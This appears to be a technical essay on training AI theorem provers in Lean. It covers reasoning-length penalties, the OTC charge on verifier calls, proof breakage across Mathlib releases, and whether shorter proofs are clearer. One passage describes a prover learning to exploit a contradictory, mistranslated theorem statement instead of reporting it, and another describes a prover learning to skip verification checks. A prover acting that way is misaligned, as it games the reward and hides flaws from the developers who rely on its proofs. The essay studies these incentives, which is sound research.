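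*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) rewards longer or shorter responses to a question depending on which are more accurate. It sorts each group of responses by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter half with that of the longer half. If one of four short responses is correct and three of four long ones are, the reward favors longer responses to that question. If the shorter half is more accurate, it favors shorter ones, and if there is no clear difference, length doesn't count. This would suit a prover whose training set mixes one-line exercises with olympiad problems. It would do little to shorten responses on theorems that every attempt proves, though, because the two halves are then equally accurate. With only four responses in each half, a difference in accuracy could also be due to chance.

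These studies report accuracy and length, which don't show whether the missing text was planning, case analysis, self-checking or repetition. Losing each of these would affect proving in Lean differently.

Lean rejects a proof that omits a case, such as one that covers even numbers but not odd ones, because a goal remains open. A model that drops case analysis from its reasoning must therefore do it in the proof script, leave it to an automation tactic, or fail.

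Lean doesn't require a plan, so a penalty on reasoning text could remove planning without Lean reporting an error for its absence. The nearest evidence that planning matters is Lu and colleagues' work on shortening proofs, where most of the gain on long proofs came from planning the changes first. Writing a proof is a harder version of that task because the prover has no finished proof to start from.

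Some self-checking is redundant if the model can call Lean. For example, redoing a long calculation by hand uses tokens when `norm_num` may settle it at once. Other checks prevent wasted proof attempts that calls to Lean would not. Suppose a model plans a proof around the lemma that $n^2+n+41$ is prime for every natural number $n$. The formula gives primes up to $n=39$, but at $n=40$ it gives 1,681, which is $41^2$. Trying that value takes one line of reasoning. Without it, the model might submit many failed proofs of the lemma, and Lean's error messages would show that each proof was wrong but not that the lemma was false.

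A direct test would train two copies of a prover on the same theorems, one with a reasoning penalty, and classify passages in their responses as planning, case analysis, checks or repetition. If the penalty removed mainly repetition, the single-attempt success rate should stay about the same.

### Charging for calls to the verifier

The best-known charge for tool calls is OTC, short for optimal tool calls. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, designed it for models that call a search engine or run code. Let $m$ be the number of calls in an attempt and $n$ the smallest number in any successful attempt at the same problem. In the GRPO version, a correct answer earns

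$$r=\begin{cases}\cos\!\left(\dfrac{m\pi}{2m+c}\right) & \text{if } n=0,\\[8pt] \sin\!\left(\dfrac{m\pi}{m+n}\right) & \text{if } n\ge 1,\end{cases}$$

and a wrong answer earns 0. The second line is a simplified form of the published formula. The constant $c$ equals the maximum number of calls, which was 3 in the experiments with code. The table gives the reward for a correct answer in that setting.

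| Fewest calls in a success | No calls | 1 call | 2 calls | 3 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | – | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 2 | – | – | 1 | 0.95 |

Wang and colleagues multiply the two parts of the reward because, when they added them, the model earned more by making fewer calls even when its answer was incorrect. Multiplication fixes that, but there is still a trade-off between reliability and fewer calls. Suppose a prover succeeds in 60% of attempts when it submits its first draft and in 70% when it checks the draft with Lean and revises it once. If some attempt has succeeded without a call, the two routes earn averages of 0.60 and $0.7\times0.81\approx0.57$. Training would favor skipping the check unless it raised the success rate above 74%.

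Ji and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much a call to Lean helps. With 32 attempts per problem on miniF2F, their two provers solved 64.7% and 75.4% of the problems with first drafts alone, and 68.4% and 76.6% after one check and revision. The gain for a single attempt could be larger. If it is similar, OTC's reward would favor dropping the check on many theorems where one unchecked draft has succeeded.

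On harder theorems, the first call isn't penalized until an attempt succeeds without one, but that protection may not last. Suppose 6 of the 24 attempts in a group skip the check, and each has a one-in-eight chance of passing. At least one will pass in 55% of groups. Wang and colleagues keep the smallest number of calls found throughout training, so after three passes through the theorems the chance rises to about 91%. From then on, that single success lowers the reward for every checked proof of the same theorem.

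OTC's effect on accuracy varies from study to study. In Wang and colleagues' tests of a 7-billion-parameter model with code as the tool, calls per problem on the 2024 AIME fell from 2.1 to 0.7 and accuracy stayed at 36.7%. On the 2025 AIME, calls fell from 2.1 to 0.8 and accuracy fell from 26.7% to 23.3%, a difference of one problem in 30. Other groups report both better and worse results.

- *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that OTC consistently lost accuracy on informal mathematics, in one case by 14.2%. It limited every method to one call per problem, so the comparison doesn't cover repeated use of a tool.
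- *ToolSciVer* (2026) found the opposite when checking scientific claims with tools for reading images. Adding OTC's term cut calls from 1.05 per example to 0.74 and raised accuracy on two benchmarks by 4.2 and 5.1 points, even though the test prompt encouraged tool use.
- Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, retrained OTC on question answering with models of three sizes. In the largest, with 27 billion parameters, calls fell to 0.01 per attempt after 300 steps. The two smaller models did not collapse.

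A collapse in verifier calls would be hard to reverse in a prover. When every attempt in a group skips the verifier, there are no attempts with calls to compare against, so training can't reinforce calling it.

Ji and colleagues' prover shows the opposite trend. During reinforcement learning, with no penalty on calls, the model used the verifier on a growing share of problems, eventually almost all of them. Ji and colleagues attribute the increase to their prompt, which tells the model that Lean will compile its draft and that it should then revise its answer. Before reinforcement learning, they also trained the model on about 7,000 examples, more than half of them corrections of failed drafts. A small reward for correct formatting may have helped too, if the format included the markers that trigger a check.

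The verifier calls seem to have been useful. One model started at 63.1% on miniF2F and reached 65.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning, but 68.4% when trained with verifier calls. The stronger model stayed at 75.6% after ordinary training and gained one point when trained with calls. A penalty like OTC's would directly discourage these calls, and ToolSciVer's result suggests that a prompt encouraging them wouldn't fully offset that.

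Some differences between Lean and a search engine might weaken the effect. A search engine returns facts that a model may already know, so the model can learn to do without some searches. Lean checks a proof that the model has just written. The result also nearly determines the reward, so a call is more valuable when the model is unsure. Skipping the call on an easy theorem does no harm, because the developers check the final proof anyway, but the model could learn to skip calls on easy theorems and then do the same on hard ones.

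Ye and colleagues use a milder penalty. They set a call budget for each task before training, so a lucky attempt can't lower it later. A correct answer receives a reward of $1+0.5\tanh(1-u)$ in the default setting, where $u$ is the share of the budget used, counting repeated calls twice, plus the share of the necessary evidence that the attempt failed to collect. With a budget of three, a correct answer that collects all the evidence in one call receives 1.29. A correct answer with no calls and no evidence receives 1, and one with six calls and all the evidence receives 0.62.

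On GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks for AI assistants, the trained 9-billion-parameter model in its more capable setting made 4.44 calls per task, down from 8.26 before training, and its success rate rose from 40.2% to 43.8%. On the simpler questions of 2Wiki, success with the same setting fell from 75.8% to 70.4%, probably because fewer of the original calls were unnecessary.

For a prover, the extra penalty for repetition may be the most useful part. Submitting the same draft to Lean twice normally produces the same result, so developers could penalize that and allow other calls without a penalty. A flat penalty per call has another weakness, because a model could reduce it by putting several lemmas in one file for Lean to check in a single call, without reducing Lean's work much. If developers care about the load on their machines, checking time is the better quantity to penalize.

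### What the final check still catches

Defenders of a reasoning penalty can reply that a model's failure to check its own work matters less in formal mathematics than elsewhere, because the kernel rejects a proof that contains an error, while a wrong answer to an informal problem may go unnoticed. The penalty can lower the success rate, but it can't make a false theorem pass, provided the final check allows only the standard axioms.

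The reply is right about soundness, but a penalty on reasoning text can still lower the success rate, which developers can measure, and reduce readable reasoning, which they may not notice. The text before a proof often explains the idea behind it in a way a mathematician can follow, and includes approaches that failed. A short script that ends in `nlinarith` may contain none of this. But long reasoning can also be repetitive or misleading, so its length doesn't show how much it explains.

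The kernel also can't check whether a formal statement matches the intended problem. Ji and colleagues produced their training theorems by having a model translate informal problems into Lean. Suppose a translation declares $x$ to be a natural number and also assumes that $x<0$. No such number exists, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. A prover that reasons about the problem before writing Lean might notice the contradiction and report it, but a training objective that rewards accepted proofs and penalizes reasoning gives it an incentive to exploit the contradiction in one line.

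## How short and automated proofs fare when libraries change

Lean checks a proof against one particular version of Lean and Mathlib. The script relies on lemmas and tactics that their maintainers keep changing, so a script that compiles today can fail after the next monthly release of Lean, even though its argument is still sound. A penalty on length or tactic count could make such failures more or less common, because it changes which lemmas and tactics a script relies on.

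### How an accepted proof stops working

The simplest cause of a broken proof is a renamed lemma. If a script contains `rw [add_sub_cancel']` and a contributor renames that lemma, Lean can't find it and reports an error at that line. To soften this, Mathlib keeps the old name working for several months and shows anyone who uses it a warning that gives the new one, as Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025) describe in *Growing Mathlib*. Loeffler (2024) points out in *To automate or not to automate?* that this doesn't help when someone changes a lemma's arguments or swaps two existing names. After a swap, the old name still exists but refers to a different statement.

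A change to the simplification set can break a proof at a line that doesn't mention the changed lemma. Suppose `simp` turns a goal into `a * (b + c) = d`, and the next tactic, `rw [mul_add]`, multiplies out the bracket. A contributor then adds a simplification lemma that replaces `b + c` with a single term. `simp` now simplifies the goal further, and `rw` fails because there is no bracket left to multiply out.

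Rewriting a tactic's implementation has the same effect on a larger scale. `field_simp`, which clears denominators, turns an equation of the form $A/D=B/D$ into $A=B$, but neither the old version nor the new one guarantees which $A$ and $B$ it produces. Zhang (2025), in *field_simp doesn't work as well in version 4.23 as it did in*, gives the example of proving that ½ + ½ = 1, which `field_simp` did alone in version 4.16 but which needs `ring` afterwards in 4.23. Conversely, if the new version closes a goal that the old one left open, a `ring` on the next line has nothing to prove, and Lean reports an error.

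An automated proof can also fail because its search slows down and hits a time or heartbeat limit, for instance when a library adds lemmas that the search then tries. In Isabelle, running the same proof on a different computer can also cause a timeout. *ProofAug* (2025) warns that results with heavy automation are reproducible only on the same processor, and mentions reconstructed proofs that failed because `smt` or `metis` timed out.

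The error often appears some distance from its cause. While updating a project on the prime number theorem, Ruben Van de Velde found places where the new `field_simp` did much less than the old one, but the proof broke only further down. He had to scroll back up to find the call that caused the error.

### AlphaProof's proofs on a newer Mathlib

In November 2025, Wieser (2025), in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, opened a thread for questions about the paper, of which he is a co-author. Three days later Timothy Chow reported that he had copied a proof from the supplement and got an error. The theorem, `putnam_2018_b5`, gives conditions on the partial derivatives of a function from the plane to itself and concludes that the function never takes the same value twice. The error was at this line:

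```lean
field_simp only [R, X, false_iff_true, AffineMap.lineMap_apply, deriv] at *
```

AlphaProof had earlier defined `R` as the function's values along a line segment. This line of the proof uses `field_simp`, a tactic for simplifying fractions, mainly to unfold that definition and others in the goal and every hypothesis. `X` appears to be the variable of Mathlib's polynomials, which play no part in the theorem. The old `field_simp` could be used this way because it also did everything `simp` does.

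Alex Meiburg replied that `field_simp` was now substantially different and suggested trying `simp only [field]`. Nobody in the thread reported whether that worked or posted a repaired proof. Any replacement must leave the goal in a suitable form for the next line of the proof, which substitutes the chain rule into it. Lean also usually stops a block of tactics at its first error, so later lines may need repairs as well. Wieser instead explained how to run the old proof in its original set-up, using the earliest commit of the project's repository and the exact version of PutnamBench linked in the paper.

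The change affected far more than AlphaProof. Rothgang (2025), in *PR for new field_simp implementation*, put the new version up for review in August 2025. Heather Macbeth, who also worked on it, explained in the same thread that many existing proofs had relied on the old tactic to do ordinary simplification. To ease the transition, the new version also came in a form that can run inside `simp`. Switching to that form fixed about 80% of the broken cases. The rest had to be repaired individually, typically by alternating calls to `simp` and `field_simp`.

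AlphaProof's penalty per tactic can't be shown to have caused this failure, since people wrote the same kind of line without one. But the proof does show that a dense script can still be explicit about the results it uses. The script that Hubert and colleagues print names more than twenty library results, which don't add to the tactic count, and also calls `norm_num`, `nlinarith` and `field_simp`. It can therefore break when a result is renamed or when the automation changes.

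### Two expectations

There are good reasons to expect automated proofs to last longer than explicit ones, and also to expect the reverse. Loeffler's discussion began with a case that favors automation. While reviewing a proof of about 20 lines with four calls to `nlinarith` and four to `field_simp`, he proposed a faster argument that named each lemma. It broke almost at once because someone renamed one of the lemmas overnight. The automated proof took four to five seconds and the explicit one could take half a second, so the choice was between saving computing time and reducing upkeep.

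Kim Morrison argued in reply that more automation often makes maintenance easier. If a step is `linarith`, a contributor can rename most lemmas about inequalities without touching it. Matthew Ballard agreed only about robust automation, which he distinguished from automation in general. Morrison also called `field_simp` "badly broken" and wanted someone to fix it, which happened the following year. The new version reduced one test case from 19,983 heartbeats to 2,979 but broke many proofs.

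Maintaining a proof also involves changing it on purpose, and Eric Wieser distinguished how easy that is from how likely the proof is to break. His example was a proof about division that calls `norm_num`. The call stops contributors from generalizing the theorem to structures without subtraction, whereas a proof that names its lemmas shows which properties it needs.

Mathlib's `says` command is meant to combine the two approaches by storing, next to an automation tactic, the explicit steps that the tactic found. Jannis Limperg objected that contributors then have to update the stored steps after a library change, even if the tactic still solves the goal. Loeffler concluded that automation is preferable in the outer parts of Mathlib unless it seriously slows the whole proof, perhaps by more than a factor of two.

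### How many proofs break

Lu and colleagues have the most direct evidence. They compiled three versions of the same Lean 4.19.0 proofs (the original, ProofOptimizer's and Lean Refactor's) without changes on ten later releases, up to 4.29.0. The originals are the Goedel-Prover-V2 proofs that ProofOptimizer shortened, although Lu and colleagues call them human-written at one point. The table shows how many still compiled.

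| Release | miniF2F: original | ProofOptimizer | Lean Refactor | PutnamBench: original | ProofOptimizer | Lean Refactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.19.0 | 194 | 194 | 194 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 4.20.1 | 194 | 194 | 194 | 71 | 70 | 71 |
| 4.22.0 | 187 | 188 | 189 | 64 | 63 | 64 |
| 4.23.0 | 151 | 170 | 175 | 61 | 50 | 51 |
| 4.26.0 | 141 | 162 | 168 | 58 | 48 | 48 |
| 4.29.0 | 140 | 161 | 166 | 52 | 42 | 43 |

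The shortened proofs lasted longer than the originals on miniF2F but not as long on PutnamBench. The miniF2F difference is probably not due to chance. By version 4.29.0, 54 of the original proofs and 28 of Lean Refactor's had failed. Even in the least favorable case, where no theorem lost both versions, the gap of 26 would be nearly three standard deviations. The corresponding gap of 9 on PutnamBench could be between one and three standard deviations, depending on how many theorems lost both versions, which can't be determined because Lu and colleagues give only totals.

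The effect of shortening seems to depend on the collection of proofs, which may be because some collections were shortened more than others. ProofOptimizer's miniF2F proofs have 22% as many tokens as the originals and failed 61% as often, while its PutnamBench proofs have 55% as many tokens and failed 143% as often. In both collections, the shortened proofs therefore had roughly 2.7 times as many failures per token. Shortening seems to remove text that could break but make the remaining text more fragile, so a proof becomes less likely to fail only if it loses more than about three fifths of its length. This calculation is rough because a proof counts as one failure however many of its lines break, and the agreement between the two collections may be a coincidence.

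The number of library results a proof uses does not fully explain how well it survives library changes. Lean Refactor reduced that number in 51% of the miniF2F proofs and 64% of the PutnamBench ones, and Lu and colleagues argue that this makes proofs more resilient. But the shortened proofs lasted less well on PutnamBench.

Many of the failures occurred at a single release, 4.23.0, the version in which Zhang also noticed the new `field_simp`. At that release, the originals lost 36 proofs on miniF2F and 3 on PutnamBench, while ProofOptimizer's versions lost 18 on miniF2F and 13 on PutnamBench. The rewrite of `field_simp` plausibly caused some of these failures, but other parts of Lean and Mathlib changed at the same time. Counting the `field_simp` calls in the failed proofs would be an easy check.

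Whole projects break much more often than single proofs. Ilin (2026), in *Lean Pool*, describes an archive in which AI agents maintain 211 independent projects. The table shows how many projects had compiler errors at each upgrade, before repairs. (The suffix "rc" marks a release candidate, a trial version.)

| Upgrade | Projects tested | Projects that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.30.0-rc2 to 4.31.0-rc1 | 59 | 44 (75%) |
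| 4.31.0-rc1 to 4.32.0-rc1 | 91 | 58 (64%) |
| 4.32.0-rc1 to 4.33.0-rc1 | 143 | 100 (70%) |
| 4.33.0-rc1 to 4.33.0-rc2 | 145 | 19 (13%) |
| 4.33.0-rc2 to 4.34.0-rc1 | 148 | 3 (2%) |
| 4.34.0-rc1 to 4.34.0 | 191 | 97 (51%) |

These rates can be high even when errors are rare, because the projects average about 15,000 lines and one error anywhere counts as a failure. If errors occurred independently, an average of only 1.2 per project would produce a 70% failure rate. The table also shows that version numbers are a poor guide to risk. The step from a release candidate to the final 4.34.0 broke 97 projects, while the step before it broke 3. Ilin counts failures by project, so the figures don't distinguish short proofs from long ones. According to the paper's disclaimer, AI wrote nearly all of it after the first page, which is a reason to treat the counts as provisional.

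Comparable figures for Isabelle and Rocq are harder to find. Baanen and colleagues cite repair tools for both systems and a study by Luan and colleagues that classified compatibility problems in Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP). Ilin mentions APRIL, a 2026 project that trains models to repair Lean proofs from compiler feedback. Research on repair can show which errors are common and how easily a model fixes them. Testing a length penalty also requires comparing short and long proofs of the same theorems, which no published study of Isabelle or Rocq seems to have done. Combining results from different Lean papers wouldn't help either, because the papers may have used different versions of the same benchmarks. Ammanamanchi and colleagues complain that papers rarely specify which version they used.

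### Rules for fragile tactics

Mathlib's `flexible` linter checks its main rule on fragile tactics. It warns when a rigid tactic acts on a goal or hypothesis that a flexible tactic has modified. Flexible tactics, such as the automation tactics `simp`, `norm_num` and `aesop`, work on many kinds of goal and leave many kinds of result. Rigid tactics, such as `rw` and `apply`, do one specific thing and may fail after a small change in the goal. The linter makes an exception for tactics such as `ring`, whose results are more predictable. Van de Velde thought the linter would probably have flagged the proofs he had to fix. The failing line in AlphaProof's proof has the same pattern, a `field_simp` call followed by a step that needs a particular goal.

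The rule doesn't discourage automation that finishes a goal, such as a proof that consists of one `nlinarith` call, since no later step depends on the result. In the middle of a proof, contributors often satisfy the linter by writing `simp only` with an explicit list of lemmas, so that later additions to the simplification set can't change the outcome. At the end of a proof, Baanen and colleagues consider plain `simp` easier to maintain, because contributors don't have to update every list when the simplification set changes. The list adds tokens, so a length penalty favors plain `simp` even in the middle of a proof, where it is bad practice.

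Other Mathlib linters limit the damage when a proof breaks. One warns if a tactic leaves several side goals and the next tactic doesn't focus on one of them, so that an error points to an identifiable branch of the proof. Packing everything into a single chain of tactics saves tokens but loses this benefit. Another linter flags raising the heartbeat limit for a whole file, because a file that needs a higher limit throughout probably has a deeper problem. Lean Pool is stricter and bans the `set_option` command from its projects.

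The AFP applies Isabelle's linters to new submissions but doesn't require existing entries to pass them, according to Baanen and colleagues. Isabelle also has tools that test how a change to the system or one theory affects the projects that depend on it. Lean had no equivalent in 2025, though its developers were planning one.

Many older AFP proofs are "apply-style", a list of commands in which each acts on whatever goal the previous one left. The text doesn't show these goals, so a reader of a broken proof can't see what the next command needed. *Apply2Isar* (2026) describes a tool that converts such proofs to Isar, Isabelle's structured style, in which the author states intermediate results. In a test on 4,461 AFP proofs, a proof's length did not seem to affect whether the conversion worked. Some conversions failed because Isabelle can print a goal as text that it then rejects or reads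 back as a different term. A penalty on tactic calls discourages stating intermediate results as Isar proofs do.

### Replaying proofs to test a penalty

Lu and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of a penalty, but they replayed finished proofs that another system had shortened. Nobody seems to have published the same test for a prover trained under a penalty. Such a prover might write quite different proofs, because it doesn't start with a long proof and compress it.

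Researchers could test how a cost term affects whether proofs survive library changes by training two copies of one prover, one with the term and one without, on the same theorems and the same version of Lean. They would collect theorems that both copies prove and compile each pair of proofs on every later release. For each proof, they would record the first release at which it fails and the type of error, such as an unknown name, an unsolved goal or a timeout. Recompiling the timed-out proofs with a higher limit would distinguish slow searches from failed ones. The results should list individually the pairs in which only one proof fails, because those pairs show a difference between the two copies.

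Two kinds of failure need separate treatment. Sometimes the theorem's statement no longer compiles because it mentions a renamed definition. Any proof of it then fails, for a reason unrelated to the penalty. A proof can also stop compiling because it was never valid. In Lean 4.9.0, a bug involving the `apply?` tactic made Lean silently drop certain theorems without the kernel checking them, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues print proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that triggered it. A release that fixes such a bug is correct to reject those proofs.

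Researchers should also measure how much effort repairs take. Replacing a deprecated name takes seconds when Lean's warning gives the new one, while a failed `nlinarith` call may need a new argument. A long proof that breaks in three places could be quicker to fix than a short one that breaks in one.

### Replay as part of a reward

Developers could give a proof a higher reward if it also compiles on other releases. Only accepted proofs need the extra checks, so the overhead grows as the prover improves. If 8 of 32 attempts pass, each additional release adds 8 checks, or 25%, and three add 75%. If all 32 pass, three additional releases quadruple the number of checks. Each release also needs its own copy of Mathlib, which has to be in memory to avoid slow loading.

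Lu and colleagues have already replayed proofs on this scale, though not as part of a reward. To label their rewriting strategies, they compiled the proofs in their collection of more than 200,000 pairs, except those from Mathlib, on Lean 4.14.0, 4.16.0 and 4.22.0 as well as 4.24.0. The three older versions added at most 1.2 million compilations. At an assumed two seconds each, these would take about 670 hours on one processor core, which is feasible for a training run.

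Developers could avoid most of this testing by choosing releases carefully, since one release with large changes gives much of the information that ten do. Of ProofOptimizer's 33 miniF2F proofs that no longer compiled on Lean 4.29.0, at least 24 had probably failed by 4.23.0, as had at least 43 of the 54 original proofs that no longer compiled.

A more serious limitation is that a reward can use only releases that already exist. A prover trained on 4.19.0 with a replay on 4.29.0 would learn to avoid the names and tactics that changed between them. It might learn to write proofs that generally hold up better when libraries change, or it might just learn to avoid `field_simp` and write proofs that break when someone rewrites `nlinarith`. To find out, developers would have to test it on later releases kept out of training.

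Linter warnings take less compute to collect than replaying proofs, because Lean produces them during the original check. A small penalty for each rigid step after a flexible one would target a known cause of breakage. It could also offset the incentive that a length penalty creates to use plain `simp` in the middle of a proof. It wouldn't protect against renamed lemmas or slower searches.

The value of any such reward also depends on how easily proofs can be repaired. In Lean Pool, agents fix failing projects after each upgrade. The archive passed its full build again after the move to 4.34.0, although the first round of repairs was not enough. If repair becomes routine, developers may prefer proofs that are easy to fix over proofs that rarely break.

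## Whether shorter proofs are easier to understand

### One theorem, two proofs

Problem A1 of the 1990 Putnam competition defines a sequence by $T_0=2$, $T_1=3$, $T_2=6$ and

$$T_{n+3}=(n+7)\,T_{n+2}-4(n+3)\,T_{n+1}+(4n+4)\,T_n .$$

The task is to find a formula for $T_n$, and the answer is $n!+2^n$. The Lean version, `putnam_1990_a1`, includes the answer in the theorem's statement, so a prover only has to prove it correct. Gu and colleagues print both a 320-token proof by Goedel-Prover-V2 and ProofOptimizer's 34-token rewrite of it.

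Both proofs use strong induction, which assumes the formula for all smaller numbers and derives it for the next one. The original first states that $T_n=n!+2^n$ for every $n$, as `h_main`. For the general case, it states the recurrence and the formula for the three preceding terms as four named facts, `h₃` to `h₆`, then runs a series of automation tactics ending with `nlinarith`. The rewrite has the same four cases (0, 1, 2 and $n+3$) but doesn't name the facts it uses. It runs `simp_all` in each case, adding one lemma about factorials in the last.

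A reader of the short version can see at a glance that the proof is an induction with three starting cases. The induction is harder to find in the original because the proof states the formula three times, each time inside the proof of the previous statement, and then adds another block to put the result in the form the theorem requires. The short version doesn't list the facts used to prove the general case, but this is a small loss because anyone familiar with strong induction could guess them.

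Neither proof shows why the formula works. The recurrence is linear, so a person can check the two parts of the formula separately. For the powers of 2, the right-hand side is

$$2^n\bigl[4(n+7)-8(n+3)+(4n+4)\bigr]=8\cdot 2^n=2^{n+3}.$$

For the factorials, the last two terms combine to $-4(n+2)!$, which leaves $(n+7-4)(n+2)!=(n+3)!$. In both Lean proofs, automation does this calculation. The 286 tokens ProofOptimizer removed were therefore mostly bookkeeping, and the shorter proof is probably easier to read.

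### When shortening helps

In 1900, David Hilbert considered adding a twenty-fourth problem to his list, asking for criteria of simplicity and for ways to show that a proof is the simplest possible. He left it out, and historians published his note only about a century later. In 2018, Michael Kinyon took up the question for automated provers, observing that the first proofs they find are far from optimal by any measure of simplicity. He described a way to simplify these proofs but left open which measures are reasonable.

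Gu and colleagues, who cite Kinyon, call length a natural notion of simplicity. They support this with examples and not with a test on readers. One of the examples is convincing. It is the 1960 olympiad problem that Kim and Yun's model solved by writing more explicit steps, and it asks when

$$\frac{4x^2}{\bigl(1-\sqrt{1+2x}\bigr)^2}<2x+9 .$$

Writing $s$ for the square root makes the problem easy. Since $2x=s^2-1$, the fraction equals $(1+s)^2$ and the right-hand side equals $s^2+8$. The inequality then reduces to $s<7/2$, which gives $x<45/8$.

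The original Lean proof has 330 tokens and at least ten named facts. One of them repeats a hypothesis, and the proof twice derives a contradiction from $(1-s)^2=0$. The fact that the fraction equals $(1+s)^2$ comes near the end, where a reader could easily take it for one more technical step. The idea is easier to find in ProofOptimizer's 125-token version, which makes that fact its main intermediate claim and leaves the remaining algebra to `nlinarith`.

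### When the reason disappears

Shortening has the opposite effect on Problem A2 of the 2015 Putnam competition. The problem defines a sequence by $a_0=1$, $a_1=2$, and $a_n=4a_{n-1}-a_{n-2}$ for $n\geq 2$. The Lean theorem states that 181 is an odd prime that divides $a_{2015}$.

The original 324-token proof first shows that $a_{n+10}$ and $-a_n$ always leave the same remainder when divided by 181. Since $a_5=362=2\times181$, the terms $a_{15}$, $a_{25}$ and so on, up to $a_{2015}$, are also multiples of 181. A reader can also use this pattern to find every multiple of 181 in the sequence, which the theorem doesn't require. None of the other terms from $a_0$ to $a_9$ is a multiple of 181, so the multiples are exactly the terms whose index ends in 5.

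ProofOptimizer's version has 82 tokens. It proves directly, by induction, that every term $a_{10n+5}$ is a multiple of 181. In the induction step, `simp_all` expands the recurrence and `omega` finishes the arithmetic. Written out, that arithmetic amounts to

$$a_{m+10}=151{,}316\,a_{m+1}-40{,}545\,a_m ,$$

where the first coefficient is a multiple of 181 and the second is one more than a multiple of 181. The repeating pattern is still the reason the proof works, but the script no longer mentions it.

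The original proof did contain waste, since its last induction includes six instances of the ten-term rule when one is enough. An editor would delete the other five and keep the rule. A length penalty gives a larger reward for deleting the rule than for deleting the extra instances, because the rule's proof takes up more tokens.

Philosophers have tried to define what makes a proof explain a theorem rather than just establish it, and none of the best-known accounts relies on length. Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a characteristic property of something in the theorem, so that changing the property produces related theorems. The linear argument for the 1990 problem meets this criterion because it works for any combination $a\cdot n!+b\cdot2^n$. If the first three terms were 3, 5 and 10, for example, the formula would be $n!+2\cdot2^n$. Neither Lean proof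 shows how the formula changes with the first terms.

Philip Kitcher sees explanation as unification. The best explanations, on his account, derive many results from a small stock of argument patterns. A single call to `simp_all` falls short of this standard even though the same line proves thousands of theorems. Kitcher anticipated this kind of case and required patterns to be strict about which arguments fit them, whereas "simplify with everything available" excludes almost none.

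Marc Lange has argued that proofs by induction generally don't explain the theorems they prove. If an induction that starts from 1 explained a result, the case of 1 would help explain the case of 5. But one could often start from 5 instead and work upwards and downwards, and then the case of 5 would help explain the case of 1. Explanations can't be circular, so Lange concludes that neither induction explains the result. A common reply is that starting from 5 is artificial and shouldn't count equally. If Lange is right, neither proof of the 1990 problem explains it, whatever its length.

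A proof can also help a reader see how someone might have thought of it. In 2024 Simon Frieder and colleagues recommended that developers of training data for mathematical models use "motivated proofs", which give a reason for trying each step. The idea comes from George Pólya. A motivated solution of the 1990 problem might start by listing the terms 2, 3, 6, 14, 40 and 152 and noticing that 152 is 120 + 32. A penalty on reasoning text would discourage this kind of explanation.

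### How mathematicians describe proofs

Surveys of mathematicians give some indirect evidence on whether shorter proofs are clearer. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, asked 255 mathematicians, more than half of them PhD students, to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and to rate, on a five-point scale, how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it. Inglis and Aberdein then used factor analysis to find groups of adjectives whose ratings rose and fell together.

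The analysis produced five factors. Inglis and Aberdein set one aside because it consisted mostly of adjectives that hardly anyone applied to their chosen proof, such as "careless" and "flimsy". They named the other four aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. Beauty and simplicity were almost uncorrelated (0.08), contrary to a long tradition. The correlation between "elegant" and "simple" was also weak, at 0.15.

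The study's list of adjectives included neither "short" nor "long", so it can't show whether short proofs are clear. The closest adjectives are "minimal", "dense" and "simple". Inglis and Aberdein report how strongly each adjective is associated with each of five factors. Multiplying two adjectives' values on each factor and adding the products gives a rough estimate of the correlation between them.

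| Adjectives | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|
| Dense and tedious | 0.41 |
| Simple and clear | 0.24 |
| Simple and explanatory | 0.22 |
| Minimal and explanatory | 0.11 |
| Minimal and clear | 0.04 |
| Dense and clear | −0.30 |

By this estimate, mathematicians who called a proof minimal were hardly more likely than others to call it clear. Simplicity was moderately correlated with clarity, and density was negatively correlated with it. Perhaps the most surprising result is that "dense" and "tedious" are linked and both belong to the intricacy factor, since "dense" suggests too little detail and "tedious" too much. A proof can therefore become harder to read by having either too little detail or too much.

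These estimates are rough, because the five factors account for only 45% of the variation in the ratings. The participants also volunteered, chose the proofs themselves and rated proofs written for people. The results may not apply to Lean scripts, in which one word can replace a page of algebra. Still, they make it risky to assume that rewarding short proofs also rewards clear ones.

### Length and structure as separate goals

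ImProver, the predecessor of the ImProver 2 model that shortened research-level proofs, can rewrite a Lean proof for different goals. Ahuja, Avigad and colleagues (*ImProver*, 2025) built it around the general-purpose model GPT-4o, which they gave examples, relevant documentation and Lean's error messages. They also inserted the proof state as a comment before each tactic to show the model what each tactic had changed.

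Ahuja and colleagues measure length by the number of tactics. Their declarative score, which is meant to capture readable structure, is the share of tactics that are `have` steps with an explicitly stated claim. A third score combines the two by subtracting 1 for every tactic and adding 5 for every stated claim. The table shows the results for the first two scores, which they tried to improve in separate runs. Proofs that ImProver failed to improve count as no change in the averages.

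| Source of the proofs | Average reduction in length | Proofs shortened | Average gain in declarative score | Proofs made more declarative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mathematics in Lean*, a textbook | 30.5% | 50.0% | 13.5 points | 34.2% |
| Compfiles, competition problems | 18.9% | 34.6% | 5.7 points | 19.2% |
| Mathlib | 6.2% | 11.5% | 4.6 points | 11.6% |
| All | 21.0% | 35.4% | 9.3 points | 24.6% |

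Ahuja and colleagues conclude that structure was harder to improve than length, although the two were about equally hard on Mathlib. ImProver improved 30.6% of the proofs on the combined score, which shows that one rewrite can do well on a mixture of the two goals. These averages don't show what happened to structure when ImProver optimized only for length.

Shortening a proof can raise or lower its declarative score, the share of its tactics that state claims. Suppose a proof has ten tactics, two of which state claims, for a score of 20%. Deleting four useless tactics raises the score to 33%. Replacing the whole proof with one automation call makes it as short as possible but lowers the score to 0. If the original proof instead gains a useful claim that takes one tactic to state and one to prove, the score rises to 25% but the proof gets longer.

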